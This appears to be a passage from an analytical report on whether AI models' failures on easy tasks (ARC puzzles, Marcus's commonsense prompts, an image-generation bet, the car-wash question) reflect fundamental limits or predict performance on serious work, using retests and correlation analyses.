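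OpenAI reports that Sol finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only pictures of the screen. That takes adequate vision, but a player who misreads the screen can usually look again and try something else, whereas someone tracing a rope gets a wrong answer if they lose track of it once.

### Failing to find the rule

The best evidence for Chollet's explanation comes from the kinds of puzzle that reasoning models got wrong in 2025. The foundation found that the models could consistently discover and apply rules when a puzzle had only one or very few, but struggled when several rules interacted or when the right rule depended on the context. They also struggled when a shape stood for something, as a symbol in a key does. In those puzzles, they tried reflecting the shapes or looking for symmetry, but never treated the shapes as having a meaning.

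If misreading were the whole problem, models should also have done badly on puzzles with one rule, but they didn't. The comparison isn't quite fair, because puzzles with several rules may also have had larger grids. Still, it suggests that 2025 models had trouble combining rules.

Very simple systems have scored higher than o3's 3%, so these low scores don't show that the models had almost no ability to adapt. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest set of instructions consistent with a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Faisal mentions a neural network with only 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% in the 2026 competition.

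These systems faced different sets of puzzles from o3, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that ARC measures how well a system adapts to puzzles made of coloured squares. If failing ARC showed a near-total inability to adapt, AlexNot would have to be better than o3 at handling unfamiliar situations, yet AlexNot can't hold a conversation or write a letter. Kamradt himself describes ARC-AGI-1 as measuring learning within a narrow domain.

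Astra's play also suggests that it can find rules. It invented a compact notation for each game to record the state of the objects and the order of its planned moves. With maximum reasoning in the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Finding solutions by trying everything would have taken many more actions. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after systems could solve the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

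It also warns against generalizing too much from the result, because in these games the same action always has the same effect and every level has a fixed goal, neither of which is true of most real problems. Kamradt, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "a meaningful step change", but the foundation does not claim Astra is an AGI.

### Practice with the format

The ARC puzzles used for official scores are hidden, so a model can't simply have memorised the answers, but it can become familiar with the type of puzzle. The foundation found a sign of this in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which described one target as "Green (3)" and a pattern as magenta, with the number 6. The model had received only the digits, and nothing in the prompt linked them to colours, so it must have learned ARC's colour code in training.

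This shows that Google's training data contained ARC material, though it doesn't mean the model had seen that puzzle before. Knowing the colour code gives little direct help, since the rule is the same whatever the colours are called. But a model that has seen many ARC puzzles will have a better idea of what sorts of rules to expect. Enclosed areas, reflections and falling objects are common in ARC, and a person who had solved a hundred puzzles would also think of them sooner.

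Deliberate practice can make a large difference. NVIDIA reports that two of its researchers won the 2025 competition with a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained further for the task, and that it outperformed far larger models. It cost about $0.20 per puzzle. Small models usually have less general ability than large ones, so most of its advantage probably came from preparation for this format.

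In mid-2026, general models that scored around 80% on ARC-AGI-2 typically cost between one dollar and several dollars per puzzle. GPT-5.5 cost $1.87 per puzzle and wrote between 40,000 and 60,000 tokens of reasoning for each, about half the length of a short novel. This may mean the models were still trying many possible rules, whereas a person considers a few.

On the games, how Astra compares with people depends on which resource one counts. Astra needed fewer actions, but its best run cost about $19,000, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game plus a small bonus for each one they finished. At household prices, the electricity a brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Chollet's idea of intelligence concerns how much experience a learner needs, so the number of actions is more relevant than the cost. But the action count leaves out any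 practice Astra may have had on similar games in training, and OpenAI hasn't published what the model trained on.

Outside the ARC format, Sol completed a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. OpenAI chose this example, and Sol had surely read about the first Slay the Spire, but practice on ARC puzzles would hardly have taught it to play.

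### Whether the test still measures novelty

Developers have given few failures more attention than ARC. The foundation has offered large prizes, and OpenAI featured its Astra score at the launch. If the argument from priorities is right, gaps should close fastest on ARC, and they did. Leading models went from under 5% to around 80% on ARC-AGI-2 in about a year, and from under 1% to over 60% on the games in about six months.

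The five years in which ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved fit the argument less well. Its defenders can say that few developers cared about the benchmark then, while Kamradt says that deep learning couldn't solve it. The prize competition and the first reasoning models both arrived in 2024, so we can't tell from the record whether attention or a new way of training led to the progress. If reasoning counts as a new kind of method, Chollet was right that the older models had a fundamental limit, although it lasted only until developers trained language models to reason.

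The low scores at each launch are weak evidence for any of these views. The foundation says it aims for puzzles that people can solve but AI still can't, so models are almost certain to score low on a new version at first, whether or not they have a fundamental limit. Later results are more informative because the designers no longer control them.

Critics who think the test has stopped measuring novelty can point to GPT-5.5. It scored about 80% on ARC-AGI-2 but 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, so what it had learned from grids apparently helped little in games. The harness didn't preserve the model's memory, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. Even with its memory preserved, the newer Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

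The hidden puzzles were new to the models but of a known kind. Solving 91% of them requires finding rules that nobody supplied, but by 2026 researchers knew what an ARC grid looked like and what sorts of rules it might contain. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 now show that a system can adapt within a familiar format, which is a real ability but a narrower one than Chollet set out to measure in 2019.

According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require models to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were both released before it, so they can't have practised on its format. If they did well above the 5% and 1% that models scored at the last two launches, practice would be a poor explanation for their scores.

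## What became of published failure lists and bets

The ARC Prize Foundation designs a new test when models catch up with the old one, which makes it hard to track a single failure over the years. A critic who publishes a fixed list of failures leaves a better record, because anyone can ask the next model the same questions. If the critic means that later models of the same kind will keep making those errors, the list is a forecast that we can score.

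### Fifteen prompts

Gary Marcus published such a list in January 2020, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could only continue a text, so Marcus gave it the start of a passage and judged what it wrote next. It correctly continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", but it couldn't add one trophy to two. Facebook's chief AI scientist had dismissed the counting errors as a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network on. Marcus answered with examples about places, causes and medical advice, and concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

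In August 2020 he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a similar critique of the next model. In June 2022 Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that he had run nine of the GPT-2 prompts and six of the GPT-3 prompts through a newer version of GPT-3.

| Prompt | Older model's continuation | Newer GPT-3, June 2022 | Alexander's verdict |
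|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another | Five trophies | Three | Right |
| One cookie on each of four plates | 24 cookies | Four | Right |
| Keys left in a pub before going home | On a genie in a tower in England | In a purse | Wrong |
| A water bottle breaks | Drops of beer remain | A third of a litre remains | Wrong |
| Drinking hydrochloric acid | You get sick of it | You probably die | Right |
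| Dropping an anvil on your foot | The foot cramps | The foot bleeds | Unclear |
| Grew up in Mykonos, speaks fluent … | Creole | Greek | Right |
| Grew up in Trenton, speaks fluent … | Spanish | Spanish | Unclear |
| Grew up in Hamburg, speaks fluent … | English | German | Right |
| Grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice | The drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip | Right |
| A table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table | Right |
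| A lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | Wears the bathing suit to court | Wears it, with excuses | Half right |
| A present for Jack, who already has a top | He will get a top | He will like a bottom | Wrong |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's | Right |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Someone founds a cremation association | Ash makes it more bitter | Right |

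The totals are five to seven out of nine for the first list and four and a half out of six for the second. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a reader of Alexander's article gave the model all fifteen prompts and judged every answer correct. The fifteen combine Alexander's lists of nine and six, though people sometimes describe them as a single list that Marcus wrote against GPT-3, and Marcus had published many more.

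The lists did badly as forecasts about these particular prompts. OpenAI's models answered most of the prompts correctly within two and a half years and all of them within a little over three.

Some of the original errors also arose because the prompts didn't make clear what kind of text to write. Alexander points out that Americans rarely tell each other, in English, that they speak fluent English, so a speaker from Trenton who claims to be fluent in a language probably means Spanish. When he rewrote the prompt about the keys as a question and answer, GPT-3 answered that they were on the table in the bar. In another early retest, *is gpt 3 capable of reasoning*, the tester told GPT-3 that it was writing a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. GPT-3 then handled all of Marcus's examples that the tester had tried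 by then.

### How Marcus and Davis chose their examples

OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) contains the full record of 157 tests. Most of the tests come in pairs that used the same prompt at two settings, one that always returned the most probable text and one that allowed some randomness. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

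These figures don't measure how often GPT-3 failed at common sense. Marcus and Davis deliberately made the prompts difficult and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game answered reasonably and didn't record how many they dropped, so the published failures could be a small fraction of the prompts they tried. They called their own totals "essentially meaningless".

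Marcus and Davis also marked some answers strictly. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner borrow a neighbour's spoon, and they marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant.

Choosing prompts because a model failed them is a reasonable way to find out what breaks it, but it biases later comparisons, even those made in good faith. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 prompts correctly, and a critic publishes the 50 it got wrong. On a second attempt, the unchanged model will get about 25 of those 50 right, which looks like an improvement from 0% to 50%.

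The original GPT-3's answers to some of the six prompts depended on its settings. For the table prompt, it suggested sawing the door in half at one setting. At the other, it suggested taking the table apart, and Marcus and Davis accepted that answer. For the cigarette prompt, it wrote about founding the cremation association at one setting and gave a sensible answer at the other. So the 2020 model had already given acceptable answers, at one of the two settings, to at least two of the four prompts that Alexander counted as clearly fixed in 2022.

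Davis and Marcus (2022) answered Alexander in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* by rerunning 80 of their prompts on the newer model, including ones the old model had got right.

| | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, 157 tests | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022, 80 tests | 50% | 40% | 10% |

With so few prompts, chance could easily produce a 5-point difference. The newer model gave fewer bizarre answers and went off topic less often, but it got some things wrong that the old one had got right. In one prompt, for example, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. The 2020 model correctly answered seven, while the 2022 model answered five. Alexander couldn't have found an error like that because he had tested only prompts that the old model failed.

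His conclusion about the fifteen prompts still holds, since GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. But his figures for 2022 exaggerate how much GPT-3 had improved by then, and rerunning all 80 prompts on GPT-4 would have given much better evidence than fifteen chosen because they had produced failures. Davis later retested some of his own problems. *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists his October 2024 follow-up on problems in mathematics and science, and Marcus's newsletter reproduces its conclusion. OpenAI's o1-preview did far better than GPT-4 had done in August 2023, even though GPT-4 had been using calculation tools.

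### Whether the categories survived

In 2022, Marcus replied to Alexander that the general problems remained. He meant the six categories in the 2020 article: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, tracking objects and people, and non sequiturs. He asked whether anyone would seriously claim that GPT-3 or its successors had solved any of them.

A category counts as unsolved as long as one failure remains in it, and people also fail in all six categories. A claim about categories becomes a forecast only if it includes a rate, such as how many new prompts about physical reasoning a tester has to write before the model gets one wrong. Marcus came close to giving a rate when he allowed that he and Davis might find fewer glaring errors per attempt in GPT-4, and that breaking it might take three paragraphs instead of one. If failures take more and more effort to find, they are becoming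 rarer, even if they never disappear.

When GPT-4 arrived, Marcus wrote in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* that it was quantitatively but not qualitatively better than GPT-3. He also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, design or training data, so outsiders couldn't explain its successes or predict its failures. The complaint is fair, but without the training data Marcus also couldn't show that the successes came from memorised examples, nor could Alexander rule it out.

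Other critics were less careful about the difference between a model and a method. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) analysed GPT-4's answers to 21 problems and concluded that the model was "utterly incapable of reasoning". This conclusion applies to one model at one time, so a later model's success on the same problems wouldn't contradict it.

### The wager that Alexander declined

In his 2022 reply, Marcus offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day. The bet applied only if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined because he expected them to find the failures.

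Marcus would very probably have won, but both men had given that outcome a high probability, so it would have been little evidence for one view over the other.

Marcus and Alexander disagreed about what the errors meant for much larger models. Marcus thought they came from the lack of an internal model of how the world works, which more text would not supply. Alexander thought that enough pattern-matching might turn into such a model. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion, and he put the human brain at a hundred trillion, a figure he called irresponsible. He argued that if a network a thousand times smaller than the brain reasons badly but better than its predecessor, its errors can't show where the improvement will stop. He also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. The child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, and Alexander doubted that anyone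 would conclude that the child had no model of the world.

The two disagreed less than their tone suggests. Alexander said he was near 50–50 on whether pattern-matching of this kind could grow into a model of the world. He was 90% confident that the first AGI would descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3, but only 40% confident that it would need no further major change of method. He therefore thought such a change was more likely than not to be necessary, but he did not accept that a list of errors showed the method had failed.

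In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. He argued that even if it did, this wouldn't show that the models were approaching AGI.

### Five pictures

Alexander made a bet with a reader, Vitor, about programs that draw pictures from descriptions. In June 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 usually drew all the things in a description but mixed up how they belonged together, a failure of what is called compositionality. Alexander expected such problems to go away with a few months of research. Vitor thought the failure showed that DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving it was "AI-complete", or as hard as building human-level AI.

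They bet $100 on whether the best image model of 1 June 2025 could draw these five pictures:

1. in stained glass, a library where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven is carrying a key in its beak
2. in oils, a factory where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
3. as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama whose tail has a bell on it
4. as a 3D render, a fox with lipstick on, held by an astronaut in space
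5. as pixel art, a cathedral with a farmer inside who is holding a red basketball

The model would draw ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one image was correct in every detail. Gwern, a writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

Three months later Alexander announced victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he counted a robot in a small hat as a farmer. His readers objected. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI employs people to rate AI output, had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted only the cat, and Alexander withdrew the claim.

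Chen's raters tried again in January 2024, and *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) records this attempt in more detail. Five people rated ten images for each prompt. DALL-E 3 got nine of the cat images and two of the farmer images right, but none of the llama, raven or astronaut images. Midjourney got none of its 50 images right. Chen asked staff who hadn't seen the prompt to describe two disputed images of the fox. In one, they described the fox as floating in front of the astronaut, so the astronaut wasn't holding it. In the other, they took the supposed lipstick for a cherry or a tongue.

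| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Chen's raters | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen's raters | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern | 5 of 5 |

Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try. This matters more than the official result because the pass rule was generous, requiring only one correct image in ten for each prompt. A model that draws a scene correctly only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of passing. DALL-E 3 passed the farmer prompt with that rate, and it got 11 of 50 images right (22%) across all five prompts. A model with a 22% success rate on each prompt would get all five right on the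 first try about once in 2,000 trials.

Alexander won the bet, but his forecasts were too optimistic. He had expected the problems to disappear within months, and had guessed that a DALL-E 3, much bigger but otherwise basically unchanged, would solve all of them within a year or two. DALL-E 3 appeared on time but failed three of the five. The bet also didn't specify how the models had to improve, so winning it doesn't show that size alone was enough.

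Vitor's stronger claim, that these pictures would require human-level AI, also did badly, since GPT-4o drew them and is not human-level AI. He could reply that five pictures fall well short of solving the problem, as Marcus argued.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but denies that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. The bet's five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on pictures like them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row, in one attempt drawing the person with both arms, the bear with two heads and the bicycle with one wheel. He found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour and predicted that they would still be easy to find at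 the end of 2027.

These errors are like DALL-E 2's. DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut, because people wear lipstick and foxes don't, and GPT-4o gave the person the usual number of arms. This supports Marcus's claim that this category of error remained. But Marcus also reports that GPT-4o got one of his own prompts right, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That picture is about as complicated as the five in the bet, and GPT-4o is unlikely to have been trained on it. The stage scene is much harder, with five figures in a fixed order, most of them abnormal in some way. Alexander found the same limit when the model could not correctly draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven holding a key. GPT-4o seems to have become better at combining parts, up to a certain level of complexity.

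### Walking to the car wash

The question that puzzled Karpathy, whether to walk or drive 50 metres to a car wash, began as a post on the social network Mastodon. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the person who posted it tried four chatbots and all four recommended walking.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models answered "drive" every time, 15 did so sometimes and 33 never did. Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells software for improving models' answers, so it has an interest in such results. But it also addressed an objection that most testers ignore, which is that people may get the question wrong too. It asked 10,000 people to choose between "walk" and "drive", and 71.5% chose "drive". People did better than most of the models, but almost three in ten got it wrong, so the question is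 a less clear case of a brittle failure than it seems.

A model could also get the right answer by accident. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" in a first trial, giving the reason that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten trials it gave the same reason but answered "walk" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that someone might need to drive the car into the car wash, but still recommended walking.

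*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, meaning that the stated distance crowds out the unstated requirement. The best test of that explanation is in *The Model Says Walk* (2026), which varied the question systematically on seven models. For each version, the researchers calculated

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

from the probabilities the model gave to the two answers when it had to choose at once. A positive score favours walking. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. At the lower end, the model considered "walk" nine times as probable as "drive", and at the upper end about a million times. Larger models were not consistently better.

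The researchers then changed the distance and compared the results with a question about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near. For a car wash, the distance shouldn't matter, so a plot of s against distance should be a flat line below zero. No model produced one. In all seven, the curve for the car wash had much the same shape as the curve for the coffee shop, only lower:

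s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) − c

where d is the distance and c is between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model. The models did give some weight to the fact that the car has to be there, but they weighed it against the distance as if it were one more consideration. When the researchers hid the distance, every model moved towards driving. This is strong evidence for salience bias in these models, since changing the supposed cause changed the answer.

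GPT-OSS-120B was the exception and favoured the answer "drive" in all six wordings. But in Wunderlich's test it answered correctly only once in ten trials, possibly because he asked about 50 metres instead of 100 or because he had the model give its reasons. Settings matter for other models too. Claude Opus 4.5 never answered "drive" in Wunderlich's test, which used each company's default settings, but a user reported that it did with reasoning switched on. For the same user, GPT-5.2 answered "walk" even with reasoning, until he added that the car was at home.

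Instructions can have an even larger effect. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials when its instructions contained only a structured way of reasoning. When the same method was placed inside two long sets of instructions like those used in commercial products, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. With the second set, it mentioned in seven trials that the car had to be at the car wash, but in five of those it still didn't recommend driving. The model had the knowledge it needed, but a customer using a product with either set of long instructions would usually have got bad advice.

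### Repairs or general progress

Later successes on the published examples are almost no evidence about how models will handle unfamiliar problems if developers fixed those examples one at a time. They are much stronger evidence if the models improved generally. People outside a company have three ways to tell which happened.

The easiest way to check whether published prompts were targeted is to try new variants. Alexander tried a similar new example alongside each of Marcus's prompts and concluded that OpenAI hadn't added the originals by hand, though he didn't publish a separate score for the new ones. Someone who rephrased a couple of the prompts for GPT-4 found that it did equally well. These checks are small, but they agree with Marcus's nightclub picture. Marcus thinks the discussed prompts were targeted, because GPT-4o succeeded on them and did worse on new ones. But he was looking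 for failures and didn't match the difficulty of the new prompts to the old ones, so the gap could come from difficulty rather than targeting.

Models trained before an example was published give cleaner evidence. Early in 2025, Marcus published errors that the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had made in tables of American states and Canadian provinces. GPT-4o had left some states out. About a week later, a user gave the request for a table of states to o1, which had come out before Marcus's article, and it listed all 50. OpenAI can't have trained o1 on the article, so this improvement was general, at least in the sense that nobody had aimed it at his examples.

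The car-wash results are messier. GPT-5, released in August 2025, answered correctly seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did. The small, older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time, and the more advanced Gemini 2.5 Pro only four times. Neither targeting nor steady progress would produce this pattern. It looks more like the case of the frogs on the log, where a new version lost an ability that nobody was checking. Some models also weren't fixed quickly after the question became famous. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, found that 22 still chose walking and 12 chose driving.

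It is also unclear how much a model improves from training on text about its predecessor's failures. An article that mocks a wrong answer also repeats it, so next-token training on the article could make the error more likely. Articles that explain the right answer might help, as might training examples that a company wrote to correct the error, but companies rarely publish enough about their training for anyone to check.

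Unpublished questions would settle most of this. A critic could write 100 prompts, publish a random half and keep the rest private until the next model comes out. Then

effect of publication = change on published prompts − change on private prompts

Suppose the old model got 20% of each half right, and the new one gets 90% of the published half and 60% of the private half. The 40-point improvement on the private prompts can't come from work targeted at them, and publication added another 30 points on the published half. Choosing the halves at random also removes the problem with Alexander's retest, because selecting prompts the old model failed raises the improvement equally in both halves. The drawback is that readers can't check the private prompts or their marking in the meantime, whereas Marcus and Davis allowed such checks by publishing everything.

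A tester using the car wash question would also need versions where the right answer is "walk", because a model could pass the original by learning to answer "drive" whenever someone mentions a car wash. In one such version, the car is already at the car wash and its owner is at home, 50 metres away.

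## Whether failures on easy tasks track performance on consequential work

A chatbot that recommends walking to the car wash might still write good code. To find out whether brittle failures predict poor results at serious work, researchers would have to test many models on both easy tasks and serious work, then check whether the models that fail the easy tasks also do worse at the work.

A plain comparison would be misleading, because newer and larger models are better at almost everything. Suppose letter counting has a correlation of 0.7 with general ability, and programming has one of 0.8. The two would then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 with each other even if nothing else connected them. The partial correlation removes this shared part:

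r(B, W | G) = [r(B, W) − r(B, G) × r(W, G)] / √[(1 − r(B, G)²) × (1 − r(W, G)²)]

Failures on easy tasks can be compared with performance on consequential work by measuring the partial correlation between models' scores on the two, controlling for general ability. If the failures reveal a limit that also affects consequential work, the correlation should be clearly positive, since models that fail at easy tasks would do worse at the work than their general ability suggests. If each failure has its own narrow cause, the correlation should be close to zero, except where the work needs the same skill. It should also be near zero if the failures occur simply because developers neglect unprofitable tasks.

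### One score from many benchmarks

The calculation needs a measure of general ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI describes a version that uses 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

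score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. On the paper's scale, GPT-4o's capability is 1.77 and GPT-5's is 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2.2 and slope 3, the formula predicts scores of 22% for GPT-4o and 79% for GPT-5.

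A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. That is enough to compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both.

One number can summarise many tests because models that do well on one usually do well on the others. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Not every analysis finds a single factor, though, and the *ADELE technical blog*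 contrasts one that found three with another that found one. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has.

Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises every correlation between benchmarks. Distances on the index also need careful interpretation. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, whose spacing depends on the assumptions of whoever built the scale.

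Still, the index also predicts performance on tasks that resemble work more than exam questions do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to fit a line between capability on the index and the logarithm of this horizon. On the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation. It gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, while METR's table from January 2026 lists 3.5 minutes and about 3.6 hours. Single benchmarks usually did worse, explaining a median of 62% of the variation. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, were less accurate than guessing the average.

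A letter-counting score would therefore have to explain some of the remaining 15% to be useful.

### What the general score leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum, taken as general ability, captured about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, had a weight of 0.27, close to the 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. So scores on at least one set of questions that seem to test for brittle failures mostly followed general ability.

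The second sum was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of office tasks and computer use, and negative weights to video questions, the hardest FrontierMath problems and VPCT, a puzzle about where a ball will land that people find easy. A colleague of the author's immediately recognised the pattern as a description of Claude.

The signs of these weights mean that, along this component, models that did worse on an easy visual puzzle did better at office tasks than their general ability suggested. A likely reason is that Anthropic put more effort into agents than into vision. The pattern is weak evidence against the view that easy failures carry over into work, because the models at the top of the list were Claude versions from 2024 and 2025, and the analysis filled in missing scores from similar models.

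Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In the "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately, and scores rise together only because customers want all of those abilities. A surprising failure on a fair test is a sign of low underlying ability in the deep world, but in the contingent world it may only mean that nobody worked on that skill.

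Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with questions the models haven't trained on, and checking whether it correlates with the general score. Brittle tasks look like good candidates, but outsiders can't see a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it. Tests that leading models fail also tend to attract more attention.

People don't fit on the single scale. Most people score nearly perfectly on VPCT and close to chance on GPQA Diamond, while many models do the opposite. When analysts extended the index to four skills, abstract puzzles and long practical tasks ended up on separate axes. However, the analysts had only 6% of the possible scores and needed extra assumptions to get a stable answer.

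### Letter counting beside school mathematics

*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) has the data for a small version of this comparison. It tested nine models on how often a letter occurs in a word and how long the word is, using 500 words for each question. It lists the results beside the models' scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

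| Model | Letter count | Word length | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.4% | 92.0% | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| InternLM 2 | 60.8% | 55.8% | 59.2% | 67.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 46.6% | 58.0% | 67.0% | 81.8% |
| Gemma 1 | 41.2% | 26.0% | 50.4% | 38.6% |
| Phi 3 | 39.0% | 64.4% | 75.7% | 82.2% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 35.4% | 41.0% | 59.3% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 | 34.6% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 78.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 30.6% | 42.4% | 58.5% | 58.0% |
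| DeepSeek V2 | 27.2% | 36.6% | 53.0% | 70.6% |

Letter counting has a rank correlation of 0.48 with MMLU and 0.33 with GSM8K. Gemma 1 came last on both benchmarks but fourth at counting letters. The correlations for word length are much higher, at 0.90 with MMLU and 0.85 with GSM8K. Both tasks are trivial for people, but they differ greatly in how well they track other abilities.

If MMLU stands in for general ability, the formula gives a partial correlation between letter counting and school mathematics of

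(0.33 − 0.48 × 0.85) / √[(1 − 0.48²) × (1 − 0.85²)] ≈ −0.17

where 0.85 is the correlation between MMLU and GSM8K. For word length, the partial correlation is 0.37. With nine models, even an ordinary rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so neither figure differs reliably from zero. These models are also long out of date, and school mathematics is not consequential work. The table is mainly useful as a demonstration of the method.

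Letter counting can also be a misleading predictor because scores can depend on how the testers prompt the model. In the paper, GPT-4o got all the counting tasks right when the researchers had it reason before answering, which eliminated an 18-point shortfall without any change to the model.

### Simple tests and the use of tools

Larger studies of simple tests have had mixed results. *CogBattery* compared 54 models on 13 tasks from psychology. The main component explained 39% of the variation in scores and rose with model size, so scores on these simple tasks also contain a general factor. *CogBattery* then tested whether a model's scores on related tasks helped predict its score on a given task. Once the general factor was accounted for, they helped little, even from one memory test to another. They reduced the prediction error by only 3%, and about one in seven random groupings of the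 tasks did at least as well.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern, finding tokens hidden in boxes, and working out a card-sorting rule that changes without warning. The models' average scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. Scores on the picture version of the pattern test had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average, but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. These results fit the idea that failures at visual puzzles mainly predict failures at other visual puzzles. But the 0.87 correlation comes from six models, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.99.

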